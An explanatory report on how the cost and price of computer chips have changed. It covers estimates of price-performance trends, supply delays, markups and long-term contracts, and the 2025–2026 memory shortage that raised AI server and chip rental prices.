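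A fall of 43% a year also looks high compared with the growth in performance. Flamm found that the performance of Intel's desktop processors on programs that run one task at a time improved by 17 to 25% a year from 2005 to 2016. If chip prices had stayed the same, performance would have become 15 to 20% cheaper each year. A much faster fall requires lower prices for new chips or a performance measure that counts the ability to run many tasks at once. According to Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*, Byrne and colleagues also acknowledged that official computer prices were falling slowly, which was puzzling if processors were still getting cheaper so quickly.

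The official index probably exaggerated the slowdown, because a matched-model index works badly when list prices stay fixed. But the evidence for a real slowdown is stronger than the evidence that prices kept falling at 43% a year.

### The cost of a computation

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), Coyle and Hampton avoided part of this problem by treating computation itself as the product. They matched processors' test scores to their inflation-adjusted release prices to calculate the cost of a given amount of computing. They did the same for graphics processors (GPUs), which game developers first used to draw images and which later became the main chips for AI. The table converts their rates from base-10 logarithms to yearly percentages.

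| | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| Graphics processors | no data | 28% (from 2006) | 17% |
| Official chip price index | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Coyle and Hampton place the slowdown in the mid-2010s, but their estimate for ordinary processors had already fallen by almost half after 2005. The 3% average for the last period covers both running many whole-number calculations at once, which became about 11% cheaper each year, and running a single task with decimal numbers, which became about 15% more expensive.

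How fast the overall cost of computing fell depends on how much computing moved to graphics processors. After 2015, the cost fell by about 4% a year if their share grew from 1% in 2006 to only 5% in 2022, or by about 17% a year if it grew to half. Coyle and Hampton had no data on actual use, so they could not say which estimate was more accurate.

### Graphics processors before the boom

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the estimate that best represents what AI researchers believed about hardware progress just before the AI boom. They combined two datasets covering 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and calculated each processor's price-performance by dividing its peak operations per second by its price. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, equivalent to the cost of computing falling 25% a year. This was close to the doubling time of 2.5 years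 that Ajeya Cotra had assumed in a 2020 forecast of AI progress.

Almost all of the gain came from better performance at similar prices. Performance alone doubled every 2.31 years, so the typical price rose by about 2% a year.

For the 26 processors in the data that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not consider this a sign that AI hardware was improving faster, because the difference was not statistically significant and laboratories may have started buying better processors. The 95% confidence interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years implies a 9-fold to 90-fold improvement over a decade. For the processors that offered the best value in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

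Earlier estimates ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, depending on the data and the arithmetic precision. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu considered estimates below two years or above three implausible, and recommended about 2.5.

A single trend for 2006 to 2021 may hide a slowdown. Coyle and Hampton used price-performance data from Epoch AI and allowed the trend to change in 2015. They found that cost fell 17% a year after that, which means price-performance doubled about every 3.7 years. The pandemic-era chip shortage may have affected the last few years of data. Both studies relied on 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out some of the gains AI developers made by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

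### How much came from volume?

Experience lowers the cost of a chip while it is in production, but it didn't necessarily cause the long-run fall in the cost of computing. Suppose a processor costs $100 to make at first and $50 three years later, after yields have improved. Its successor also starts at $100 and ends at $50, but is 2.5 times as fast. The cost of performance has fallen by 60% from one generation to the next. Learning halved the cost of both processors, so the 60% fall comes entirely from new equipment and design.

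Pillai argues that this is roughly what happened, and cites an estimate by Aizcorbe that the average cost of making a processor over its lifetime rose by 3.7% from 1993 to 1999. Flamm likewise leaves out the yield gains from experience with a particular chip, but counts the higher yields of successive generations, which helped keep the cost of processing silicon steady. Learning within each generation therefore probably contributed little directly to the long-run fall, although lessons carried over between generations may explain some of those higher yields.

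Sales volume may have contributed much more by paying for the next generation of chips. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* describes a cycle in which better chips create a larger market, which pays for the research and factories that produce better chips. Volume also determined which products could use the newest nodes. A set of lithography masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 at Intel's 130 nm node in 2001, but an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. The newer set adds $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer when spread over 5,000 wafers, but $200 to $360 when spread over 50,000.

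Pillai's model cannot measure this indirect effect, because it assumes that equipment makers innovate at a rate independent of chip sales. High volume was also not enough to maintain the earlier pace of new nodes. Intel's two-year cycle ended in 2014, even though the company shipped a record 100 million processors in the third quarter of that year.

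## Why can the price of chips rise while their cost falls?

The price of a chip rises when buyers want more chips than existing fabs can make, even if each chip is getting cheaper to produce. A full fab can add little output until new buildings and machines are ready, which takes years. In the meantime, extra spending mostly bids up the price. High prices encourage chipmakers to build more fabs, and if these open at about the same time, prices can fall below the cost of production.

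### How long new capacity takes

A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives three to five years for a typical fab with 1,200 production tools. Semiconductor Digest reports that American fabs take 38 months from permits and design to first wafers, and European fabs take 34. Builders in Taiwan finished one very large fab in about 20 months, although that figure may exclude permits and design.

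Spending therefore affects supply only after a long delay. In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that this would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He expected most of the new supply in 2028 and 2029.

Until then, TSMC has to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. Besides converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm, it plans to close two old fabs that process small wafers and use the space to support leading-edge production. Wei also credited AI with raising productivity in TSMC's fabs by 1 or 2%. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches the planned level, but in April 2026 it announced three more 3 nm fabs, with volume production due between early 2027 and 2028.

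Memory makers face similar delays. The table uses company announcements that Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle* collected.

| Memory project | Start | Result or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, first line at Pyeongtaek | May 2015 | In mass production by July 2017 |
| Micron, first Idaho fab | September 2022 | First wafers in mid-2027 (originally 2025) |
| SK hynix, M15X | April 2024 | Building due in November 2025 |
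| Micron, existing cleanroom in Taiwan | Purchase completed in March 2026 | Substantial shipments from mid-2027 |

Even with a finished cleanroom, Micron expects to wait more than a year for substantial output.

Packaging can also limit supply. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to restrict customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing technology that could take on some of the work. TSMC is also developing a new packaging method. In April 2026 it was building a pilot line and expected production a couple of years later.

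Buyers can't easily avoid the wait by switching to another foundry, even one with spare capacity. According to Wei, a customer needs two to three years to design a product for an advanced process and another one to two years to bring it to high-volume production.

### How much of the extra spending buys more chips?

Supply elasticity, the percentage by which quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%, determines how spending divides between more chips and higher prices. If the elasticity is e, and price and quantity both start at 1, then

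quantity = price^e

Spending is price times quantity. Since price equals quantity^(1/e),

spending = quantity^(1/e) × quantity = quantity^((1 + e)/e)

Solving for quantity and price gives

quantity = spending^(e/(1 + e))

price = spending^(1/(1 + e))

Suppose spending on chips doubles and the elasticity of supply, e, is 0.5. Quantity rises 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)) and price rises 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)). If e is 2 instead, quantity rises 59% and price rises 26%.

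| Supply elasticity | Increase in quantity | Increase in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |

A chip's cost can fall while its price rises. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $10,000. If spending on chips doubles and the elasticity of supply is 0.5, the price rises to about $15,900. If better yields also lower the cost by 10%, to $4,500, the seller's price goes from 2 times the cost to about 3.5 times.

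The elasticity depends on how long makers have had to respond. It is close to zero over a few weeks, when the fabs are full and the wafers for the next deliveries are already in production. It is higher over a year, because makers can convert tools and raise yields, and higher still once new fabs open. If spending stays at its new level while e rises from 0.5 to 2, the price in the example falls back from $15,900 to $12,600, even if costs fall no further.

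The supply of chips to AI companies is also more elastic than the total supply, because AI companies can outbid other buyers. TSMC reported in July 2026 that rising component prices were hurting consumer electronics and other price-sensitive markets. When phone makers buy fewer chips, suppliers can shift some of the freed capacity to AI without building more.

### When one part is scarce

An AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, so a shortage of one part limits the output of complete modules. If the quantity of modules rises by a small percentage q, the price of each part rises by q divided by that part's supply elasticity. Adding these increases, weighted by each part's share of the total cost, gives the elasticity of the whole module:

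1/e = (share₁/e₁) + (share₂/e₂) + …

Suppose memory makes up half the cost of a chip and has a supply elasticity of 0.25, while everything else has a supply elasticity of 2. Then 1/e = 0.5/0.25 + 0.5/2 = 2.25, so the overall supply elasticity, e, is about 0.44. Doubling spending would raise output by about 24%, ignoring the change in cost shares as memory becomes more expensive. If the supply of everything else were unlimited, e would still be only 0.5 and output would rise by 26%. Adding packaging or processor capacity would therefore raise output only slightly until memory makers could expand.

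The company with the bottleneck doesn't always collect the price increase. TSMC says its pricing is "strategic, not opportunistic", and Wei has ruled out suddenly charging four or five times as much because customers could not survive it. When a foundry charges less than buyers would pay, it has to ration its wafers by something other than price. A chip designer that receives enough wafers can sell its scarce chips for more and keep the difference.

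TSMC's profits have still benefited from the boom. Its finance chief said in January 2026 that price increases over the previous few years had only just covered inflation in equipment, materials and labour, and that getting more output from its fabs, through high utilisation and productivity, had contributed more to its profitability. Investors and customers cannot check how much each factor contributed.

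### Booms, gluts and delayed supply

Agricultural economists described a similar problem in the pig market in the 1920s. High prices encouraged farmers to raise more pigs, and the price fell when these reached the market together. In 1938 the American economist Mordecai Ezekiel set out the general case as the cobweb theorem, in which producers decide how much to make based on the latest price but their output arrives one period later. For small changes,

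next price gap = −(supply elasticity / demand elasticity) × current price gap

The price gap is the percentage by which the price differs from its normal level. Suppose the price is 20% above normal, the delayed supply elasticity is 0.5 and the demand elasticity is 1. Output rises by 10% in the next period, which pushes the price to 10% below normal. Producers then cut output, and the price rises to 5% above normal. The gap shrinks each period because supply responds less strongly than demand. If supply responded more strongly, the gap would grow.

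Chipmakers can plan for the years it takes to build a fab, but they don't know how much capacity their rivals will add. In a simple model by Silicon Almanac, memory makers plan new fabs around their forecasts of demand and build extra capacity when prices are high. Demand grows steadily except for one early surge. If fabs take two years to build, the price still swings between 77% and 131% of cost in the last four years of the simulation. If new capacity arrives immediately, the price settles within 10% of cost. These numbers are only an illustration, because the memory makers in the model don't learn from earlier cycles.

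The memory shortage of 1988 and 1989 shows that a glut can lead to a shortage. Heavy losses during the glut of the mid-1980s had driven several American companies out of the memory business, and the 1986 trade agreement led Japan to restrain output. When demand from computer makers then grew, memory prices rose instead of falling as usual. They fell again as production of the next generation of chips expanded.

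The delay is clearer in the case of memory chips. The Japanese memory maker Elpida invested heavily in new capacity in 2006 and 2007. By the end of 2007, memory makers were selling chips for less than the cash cost of making them, and they lost an estimated $7 billion in 2008. The German maker Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009. Elpida filed for reorganisation in 2012 and, in its notice, blamed the industry's investments of 2006 and 2007 for creating too much supply.

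Memory prices rose again from 2016 to 2018. Samsung had started building its Pyeongtaek fab in 2015, but the first line did not reach mass production until 2017. DRAM revenue fell by 37.1% in 2019. Revenue is price times quantity, so if makers sold 15% more memory that year, the average price per bit fell by about 45%. Production costs were probably falling throughout, but far too slowly to explain such a drop.

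Cryptocurrency miners caused similar swings in the price of graphics cards, first around 2017 and again in 2021, when resellers at times charged more than double the list price. Prices fell quickly after mining became less profitable, partly because miners sold their used cards. Reselling chips bought in a boom makes the bust worse because they compete with new ones. Used AI chips could have the same effect if demand for AI fell sharply.

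The next large additions to supply are due at about the same time. TSMC expects most of the output from its 2026 spending in 2028 and 2029, and Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron's new fabs will contribute more in 2028. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' concern that memory could return to oversupply. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies expect shortages to last for years despite their higher spending. They have a commercial reason to say so, since buyers who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts. But fabs that open together cause a glut only if demand grows more slowly than their output.

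### Markups at each stage

Several companies in the supply chain can charge much more than their costs. An equipment maker sells tools to a foundry, which sells wafers to a chip designer. The designer also buys memory, then sells finished chips to a cloud company, which rents them out. Each markup raises the next company's costs.

When chips pass through two companies with pricing power, customers can pay even more than if a single company owned both stages. Suppose buyers would purchase 100 − P chips at a price of P dollars, and each chip costs $20 to make. A single company would earn the most by charging $60 and selling 40 chips, for a profit of $1,600. If a separate manufacturer sells the chips to a designer, the manufacturer earns the most by charging the designer $60, and the designer then earns the most by charging buyers $80. They sell only 20 chips and earn a combined $1,200, so buyers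 pay more while the two companies together earn less. Economists call this double marginalisation.

The example doesn't apply directly to a shortage, when fabs can't make more chips even if someone lowers the price. Removing one company's markup may then only let another company charge more.

Gross margins give a rough idea of the markups. Micron forecast a gross margin of about 86% for the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, which means its prices would be about seven times its production costs. At such margins, buyers gain far more from the end of a shortage than from faster learning.

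A margin that high is hard to explain by the small number of sellers alone. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had 87.6% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Irwin and Klenow applied a Cournot model to earlier memory chips, using a demand elasticity of 1.8. In that model, three equal firms would charge 23% more than the cost of making one more chip, and twenty would charge 3% more. AI companies may respond less to price than those earlier buyers did, which would raise both figures, but fabs running at full capacity probably account for much of the rest of the margin.

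### How entry and buyers' own designs reduce markups

New competitors reduce markups if they can afford to enter and catch up. Siebert and Zulehner report that the number of DRAM makers grew from 15 for the 4K generation to 30 for the 4-megabit generation of the mid-1990s, then fell to 8 for the 1-gigabit chips of 2004. Meanwhile, the price of a plant of a given size rose from $500 million in 1985 to $2.5 billion in 1999 and about $5 billion in 2007. High profits still attract newcomers, and the Chinese maker CXMT had reached 9.5% of DRAM revenue by mid-2026.

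A cloud company can avoid the chip designer's markup by designing its own chips, as Google does with its TPU. It must then pay for the design, and it still pays the margins of the foundry and the memory makers. Its chips also need the same scarce capacity as Nvidia's. Wei said that the different kinds of AI processor all use TSMC's leading-edge processes, and TSMC works with customers to divide the wafers among them. Buyers' own designs can therefore reduce Nvidia's markup without increasing the total supply of computing.

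Building a new fab would take several years to increase supply. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called TeraFab. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC is discussing a partnership with TeraFab but insists on operating any shared factory itself. An agreement on those terms would bring in another company's money without creating an independent competitor for TSMC.

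### Why chipmakers hold back

A chipmaker loses some sales if it builds too little capacity, but it may have to pay for an idle fab if it builds too much. Wei told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC.

Customers' forecasts can overstate total demand. If two cloud companies both expect to win the same $10 billion of business, each may order enough chips to serve it, although only one will need them. Wei said he believed that every customer was telling him the truth, but that their forecasts added together were not true. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and checks progress on data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

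A large producer has another reason for caution, because new capacity lowers the price of everything it already sells. Suppose an industry sells 100 chips at $10 each, and selling ten more would lower the price to $9.20. A newcomer that made the extra ten would take in $92. A company that already made all 100 would gain only $12, as its revenue would rise from $1,000 to $1,012. The established company would add the capacity only if it feared that someone else would, or if it expected demand to grow.

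Chipmakers can also lose out by waiting to build. In September 2022 SK hynix announced that it would start building its M15X fab that October, in time for an upturn it expected in 2025. Memory prices then collapsed, and construction did not begin until April 2024, with completion planned for November 2025. At that pace, a fab started in October 2022 would have been finished around May 2024. The delay saved money during the bust but left the company with less capacity when demand recovered.

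Chipmakers can limit the risk by committing to a project in stages. In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona without a fixed timetable, and said the schedule would depend on demand. TSMC can therefore slow down if orders fall, so the announcement does not guarantee $100 billion of new capacity by any particular year.

### Who carries the risk of a glut?

Prepayments and long contracts move part of the risk to the buyer. According to Fortune (2026), Micron has signed 16 agreements that run from 2026 to 2030 and require customers to pay for agreed volumes whether or not they still want them. Customers have provided $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. Each contract also sets a minimum price and a maximum close to the market price in the second quarter of 2026.

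A minimum price can make a fab worth building even if the chipmaker is less confident about demand. Suppose a fab costs $28 billion and would earn $40 billion over its life if demand stays high, but only $12 billion in a glut. The investment breaks even if the chance of high demand is 57%. Now suppose a contract with a minimum price lowers earnings to $36 billion if demand stays high and raises them to $22 billion in a glut. The fab then breaks even at a 43% chance of high demand.

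As the contracts have grown, Micron has raised its investment forecast for fiscal 2026, from about $20 billion in December 2025 to about $27 billion in June 2026. Its forecast for the previous year was about $14 billion. High memory prices would have encouraged the same increase, so the contracts may not have caused it. The $22 billion in guarantees is also less than half the revenue Micron forecast for a single quarter, so in a severe glut it would still depend on customers honouring the rest of their commitments.

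Other memory makers rely on long contracts too. Han (2026), in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*, reports that these contracts cover about 70% of capacity at the two large South Korean makers, 60% at Micron and 50% at the Japanese maker Kioxia. Contracts are also getting longer, from three years to five.

Buyers without a contract then have to compete for what is left. Suppose a maker has promised 70 of every 100 chips to contract customers, and other buyers want the remaining 30. If those buyers start to want 40, total demand rises by only 10%, but demand for the uncommitted chips rises by a third. The price of those chips can jump while the contract price barely moves. In a glut, buyers without contracts can benefit from falling prices, while contract customers must keep paying at least the agreed minimum until their contracts end.

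## What has happened to the price of AI chips since 2023?

From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more computing performance each year. Most of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. In 2026 a memory shortage raised the price of AI servers, and chip rental prices also rose. AI companies still kept lowering the price of their models' output.

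### A plateau, then a jump

Epoch AI based the 49% figure on sales and prices of 24 chips. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the money buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Performance is peak operations per second, adjusted for the bit length of the numbers, and all spending is in late-2025 dollars. Chips that sell in large numbers count for more, so the result reflects what buyers bought, which was usually not the best-value chip available. In the trend fitted to the 12 quarters, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval for its yearly growth rate is 36% to 66%.

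Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100% a year after that, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced earlier models. In the table, which is calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
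| Early 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0.92 | 0% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | $38.5 billion | 1.29 | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $42.9 billion | 1.96 | 60% |
| Late 2025 | $60.1 billion | 2.32 | 79% |

A single yearly rate doesn't describe this series well. In mid-2024 an analyst would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, but a year later that the price of computing was halving every year. In the last quarter of 2025, when most buyers had already switched to Blackwell, performance per dollar grew only 2 or 3% from the previous quarter.

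Nvidia's H20 chip makes the plateau look flatter. Nvidia designed it for China to comply with US export rules, and it offers less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, average performance per dollar would have grown by about 12% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024. Sales of the H20 had almost ended by late 2025, which raised the average without making any chip cheaper.

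Growth of 49% a year in performance per dollar means that the price of a given amount of performance falls by 33% a year. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that it fell by 25% a year from 2006 to 2021, but the difference is weak evidence that the decline has accelerated. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, performance per dollar doubles every 2.3 years, close to the 2.46 years that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated. They also measured 32-bit performance and did not weight chips by sales.

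### Little sign of learning in the prices

The performance per dollar of AI chips hardly changed between early 2023 and mid-2024, while quarterly spending on them rose sevenfold. Over the following year, performance per dollar doubled while spending rose by 60%. If experience quickly made AI chips cheaper to buy, performance per dollar should instead have grown fastest when sales did.

Nvidia sold the H100 and the closely related H200 in large numbers for three years, so any learning within one generation should show up in their price. Epoch AI treats the two as one product, priced at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Dividing spending by price suggests that cumulative sales since the start of 2023 grew from about 0.9 million chips at the end of 2023 to 4.3 million at the end of 2025, a little over two doublings. The inflation-adjusted price fell by 18%, or about 8% per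 doubling.

This is less than half the 20% learning rate that most studies of chipmakers found, but it is based on a price that Nvidia sets. Epoch AI also assumed that the price fell slowly, and did not record individual sales. Nvidia's markup is so large that production costs could have fallen much faster with little effect on the price.

For every other chip, Epoch AI uses one price throughout, so its data leave out any later discounts. All the measured improvement from the H100 to Blackwell therefore comes from the switch to a new product. Research and design produced that improvement, and revenue from earlier chips helped pay for that work. High sales may therefore have lowered the cost of computing indirectly, but the improvement is almost no evidence that making more of the same AI chip quickly makes it cheaper to buy.

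Peak performance may also overstate what buyers gained. If a new chip calculates three times as fast but its memory is only twice as fast, a program limited by memory speed runs at most twice as fast. Prices are uncertain too, because they vary with the customer, order size and date. If Blackwell buyers paid 15% more than Epoch AI assumes, they got 13% less performance per dollar than it estimates.

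### Nvidia's chips compared with Google's and Amazon's

At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 on the same scale and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.4, compared with 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip. But Epoch AI's prices include Nvidia's profit and leave out any profit for Google or Amazon.

Nvidia's margin is large enough to explain the whole gap. If Google sold the TPU v6e at a gross margin of 60%, buyers would get the same peak performance per dollar as from the GB300. Amazon's chip would match the GB300 at a margin of 47%. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. If the GB300 costs about a quarter of its price to produce, it would score about 9 based on production cost, well above both competitors' chips.

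That calculation is too rough to rank the designs. Nvidia's margin covers everything it sells, including networking equipment, and the amounts Google and Amazon pay include their partners' profits.

Trainium2 and the TPU v6e accounted for only 5% of spending in late 2025. If companies shift spending toward chips like these, the average dollar will buy more performance even if manufacturing does not improve. Outside customers may gain less than Google. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly, but Epoch AI's data do not yet include those sales or the prices outside customers pay.

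Nvidia expects its gross margin to shrink a little. *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's account of Nvidia's November earnings call, gives a forecast of 71 to 72% for the next quarter and 72 to 73% for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. If the margin fell from 74.8% to 71.5%, production costs would take up 28.5 cents of each dollar of sales instead of about 25.

### Memory becomes most of the component cost

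Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent about $22 billion on components for their AI chips in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

| Component | Share in early 2024 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
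| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Memory's share rose by more than the uncertainty about memory's cost can explain. That uncertainty alone gives a range of 48 to 56% for early 2024 and 60 to 67% for late 2025. The ranges would overlap only if Epoch AI had also made large errors in the opposite direction on all the other components.

Until the end of 2025, memory's share grew mainly because chips had more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about twice the H200's 141 GB.

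Component spending also gives a rough idea of how fast production costs fell. From 2024 to 2025, the total performance of chips sold rose about 3.1 times, while component spending rose about 2.4 times. Component cost per unit of performance therefore fell by about a quarter, while the price of performance fell by 48%. This suggests that lower markups contributed to the fall in price. But the two datasets cover slightly different chips, and companies buy components months before they sell the finished product, so the comparison could be quite inaccurate.

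The main bottleneck in chip production moved as spending grew. According to Epoch AI, packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its capacity. Memory then became the tighter limit, and the four chip designers used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) produced in the second half of 2025. They used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers, so they could get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. That will become harder as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3 nm process.

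### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for wafers. As AI companies ordered more HBM, less capacity remained for the memory in servers, computers and phones, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). AI also raised demand for ordinary memory, because AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and need more conventional processors, which use ordinary memory, to coordinate the work.

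DRAM prices began to surge in late 2025. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported that TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 45 to 50% that quarter. For 2026, 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) reports increases of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, with another 20% expected in the fourth. TrendForce forecast a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10 to 15%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). It expects prices to rise more slowly in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

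| Quarter | Change in DRAM price from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | about +80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about +40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10 to 20% (forecast) |
| First quarter of 2027 | +5 to 10% (forecast) |
| Second quarter of 2027 | +3 to 8% (forecast) |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2027 | 0 to +5% each (forecast) |

By these figures, DRAM costs 2.8 to 3 times as much at the end of 2026 as in the first quarter. The forecasts for 2027 would add another 8 to 31%. Price growth is therefore slowing sharply, but TrendForce does not expect prices to return to their old level by the end of 2027. Some buyers pay less than the market price because their long-term contracts limit increases (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

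The first signs of weaker demand appeared in the autumn. In late November, TrendForce lowered its forecast for 2027 memory revenue because some cloud companies had begun to cut orders, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). TrendForce expects other cloud companies to buy the DRAM instead, and DRAM to remain scarce. It expects a surplus and falling prices for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off.

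Even under the lowered forecast, DRAM revenue grows 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. Much of that growth comes from price increases that have already happened. If prices follow the middle of the ranges in the table, the average price in 2027 will be about 60% higher than in 2026, because memory was still much cheaper in early 2026.

A month earlier, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's expectation of higher output, unless the sources meant the memory left over for buyers without long-term contracts.

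HBM prices rose later than those of ordinary memory. Makers sell HBM under yearly contracts, so they could not raise its price as the market tightened, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, HBM had become less profitable than some ordinary server memory. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that HBM had cost four to five times as much as server memory, and that TrendForce expected this to narrow to one to two times by the end of 2026. Memory makers can therefore demand more for HBM by threatening to use the wafers for something else.

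The next memory contracts could make AI chips much more expensive to build. TrendForce puts the 2027 price of HBM4, the newest generation, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, compared with about $1.90 for the B200's memory. At those prices, a chip with as much memory as the B300 would need $6,900 to $12,700 of HBM4, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire production cost of a B200. HBM4 is also faster, so the shortage does not account for the whole price difference.

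In August, TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that memory would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. Together, these figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%. TrendForce has since lowered its memory forecasts, so 68% is probably too high.

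Micron is due to add memory capacity in Idaho and Taiwan from mid-2027, but this will bring only limited relief that year. Epoch AI expects memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

### Price increases reach the server

TSMC's price increases were small by comparison. Uko (2026), in *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'*, reports increases of 5 to 10% on processes that account for 74% of TSMC's wafer business. A 10% increase would add about $90 to the cost of the two processor dies in a B200. Other parts are also getting more expensive. Chen (2026), in *Beyond GPUs*, reports that the Japanese company Murata planned to charge 10 to 40% more from July for the capacitors that steady the power supply in AI servers and high-end cars.

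Memory has a much larger effect on the final price. Server makers told some of Nvidia's biggest customers that systems shipping in early 2027 would cost over 15% more in many cases, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). The increases apply to both Blackwell and Rubin systems and depend on how much memory each system contains.

*AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that server manufacturers raised prices for customers who had signed contracts months earlier. The cost of some servers with conventional processors and a lot of memory tripled.

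At the 2023–2025 rate of progress, better chips would make up for a 15% price increase in about four months and a 45% increase in about eleven. The actual effect in 2026 and 2027 depends on how quickly buyers move to Rubin and what they pay for it. Nvidia earned nearly $20 billion from Rubin in its first quarter of shipments, or about 19% of its data-centre revenue. Blackwell took a similar share of AI chip spending in its first quarter, just before performance per dollar jumped. But Nvidia has not disclosed Rubin's average selling price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so the size of any new jump is hard to predict.

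Nvidia has tried to secure supplies well in advance. Its commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. By November its purchase commitments of all kinds came to $390 billion, which would cover more than three years of production costs at the latest quarterly rate, or less if sales keep growing. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, adds that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the coming fiscal year.

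### Old chips cost more to rent

Chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones come out, but the H100 has become more expensive. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, and $2.74 for actual deals with specialised AI cloud companies. A year earlier, SemiAnalysis had reported $1.70 for one-year contracts. The apparent increase from $1.70 to $2.74, about 60%, is approximate because the measures differ, but other evidence also indicates a rise.

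Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on the November earnings call that customers were renewing long contracts for H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price. She also said rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. High rents for old chips make new ones look like safer investments, so Nvidia has a reason to highlight the largest increases. But cloud companies have also raised their own prices. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% in October.

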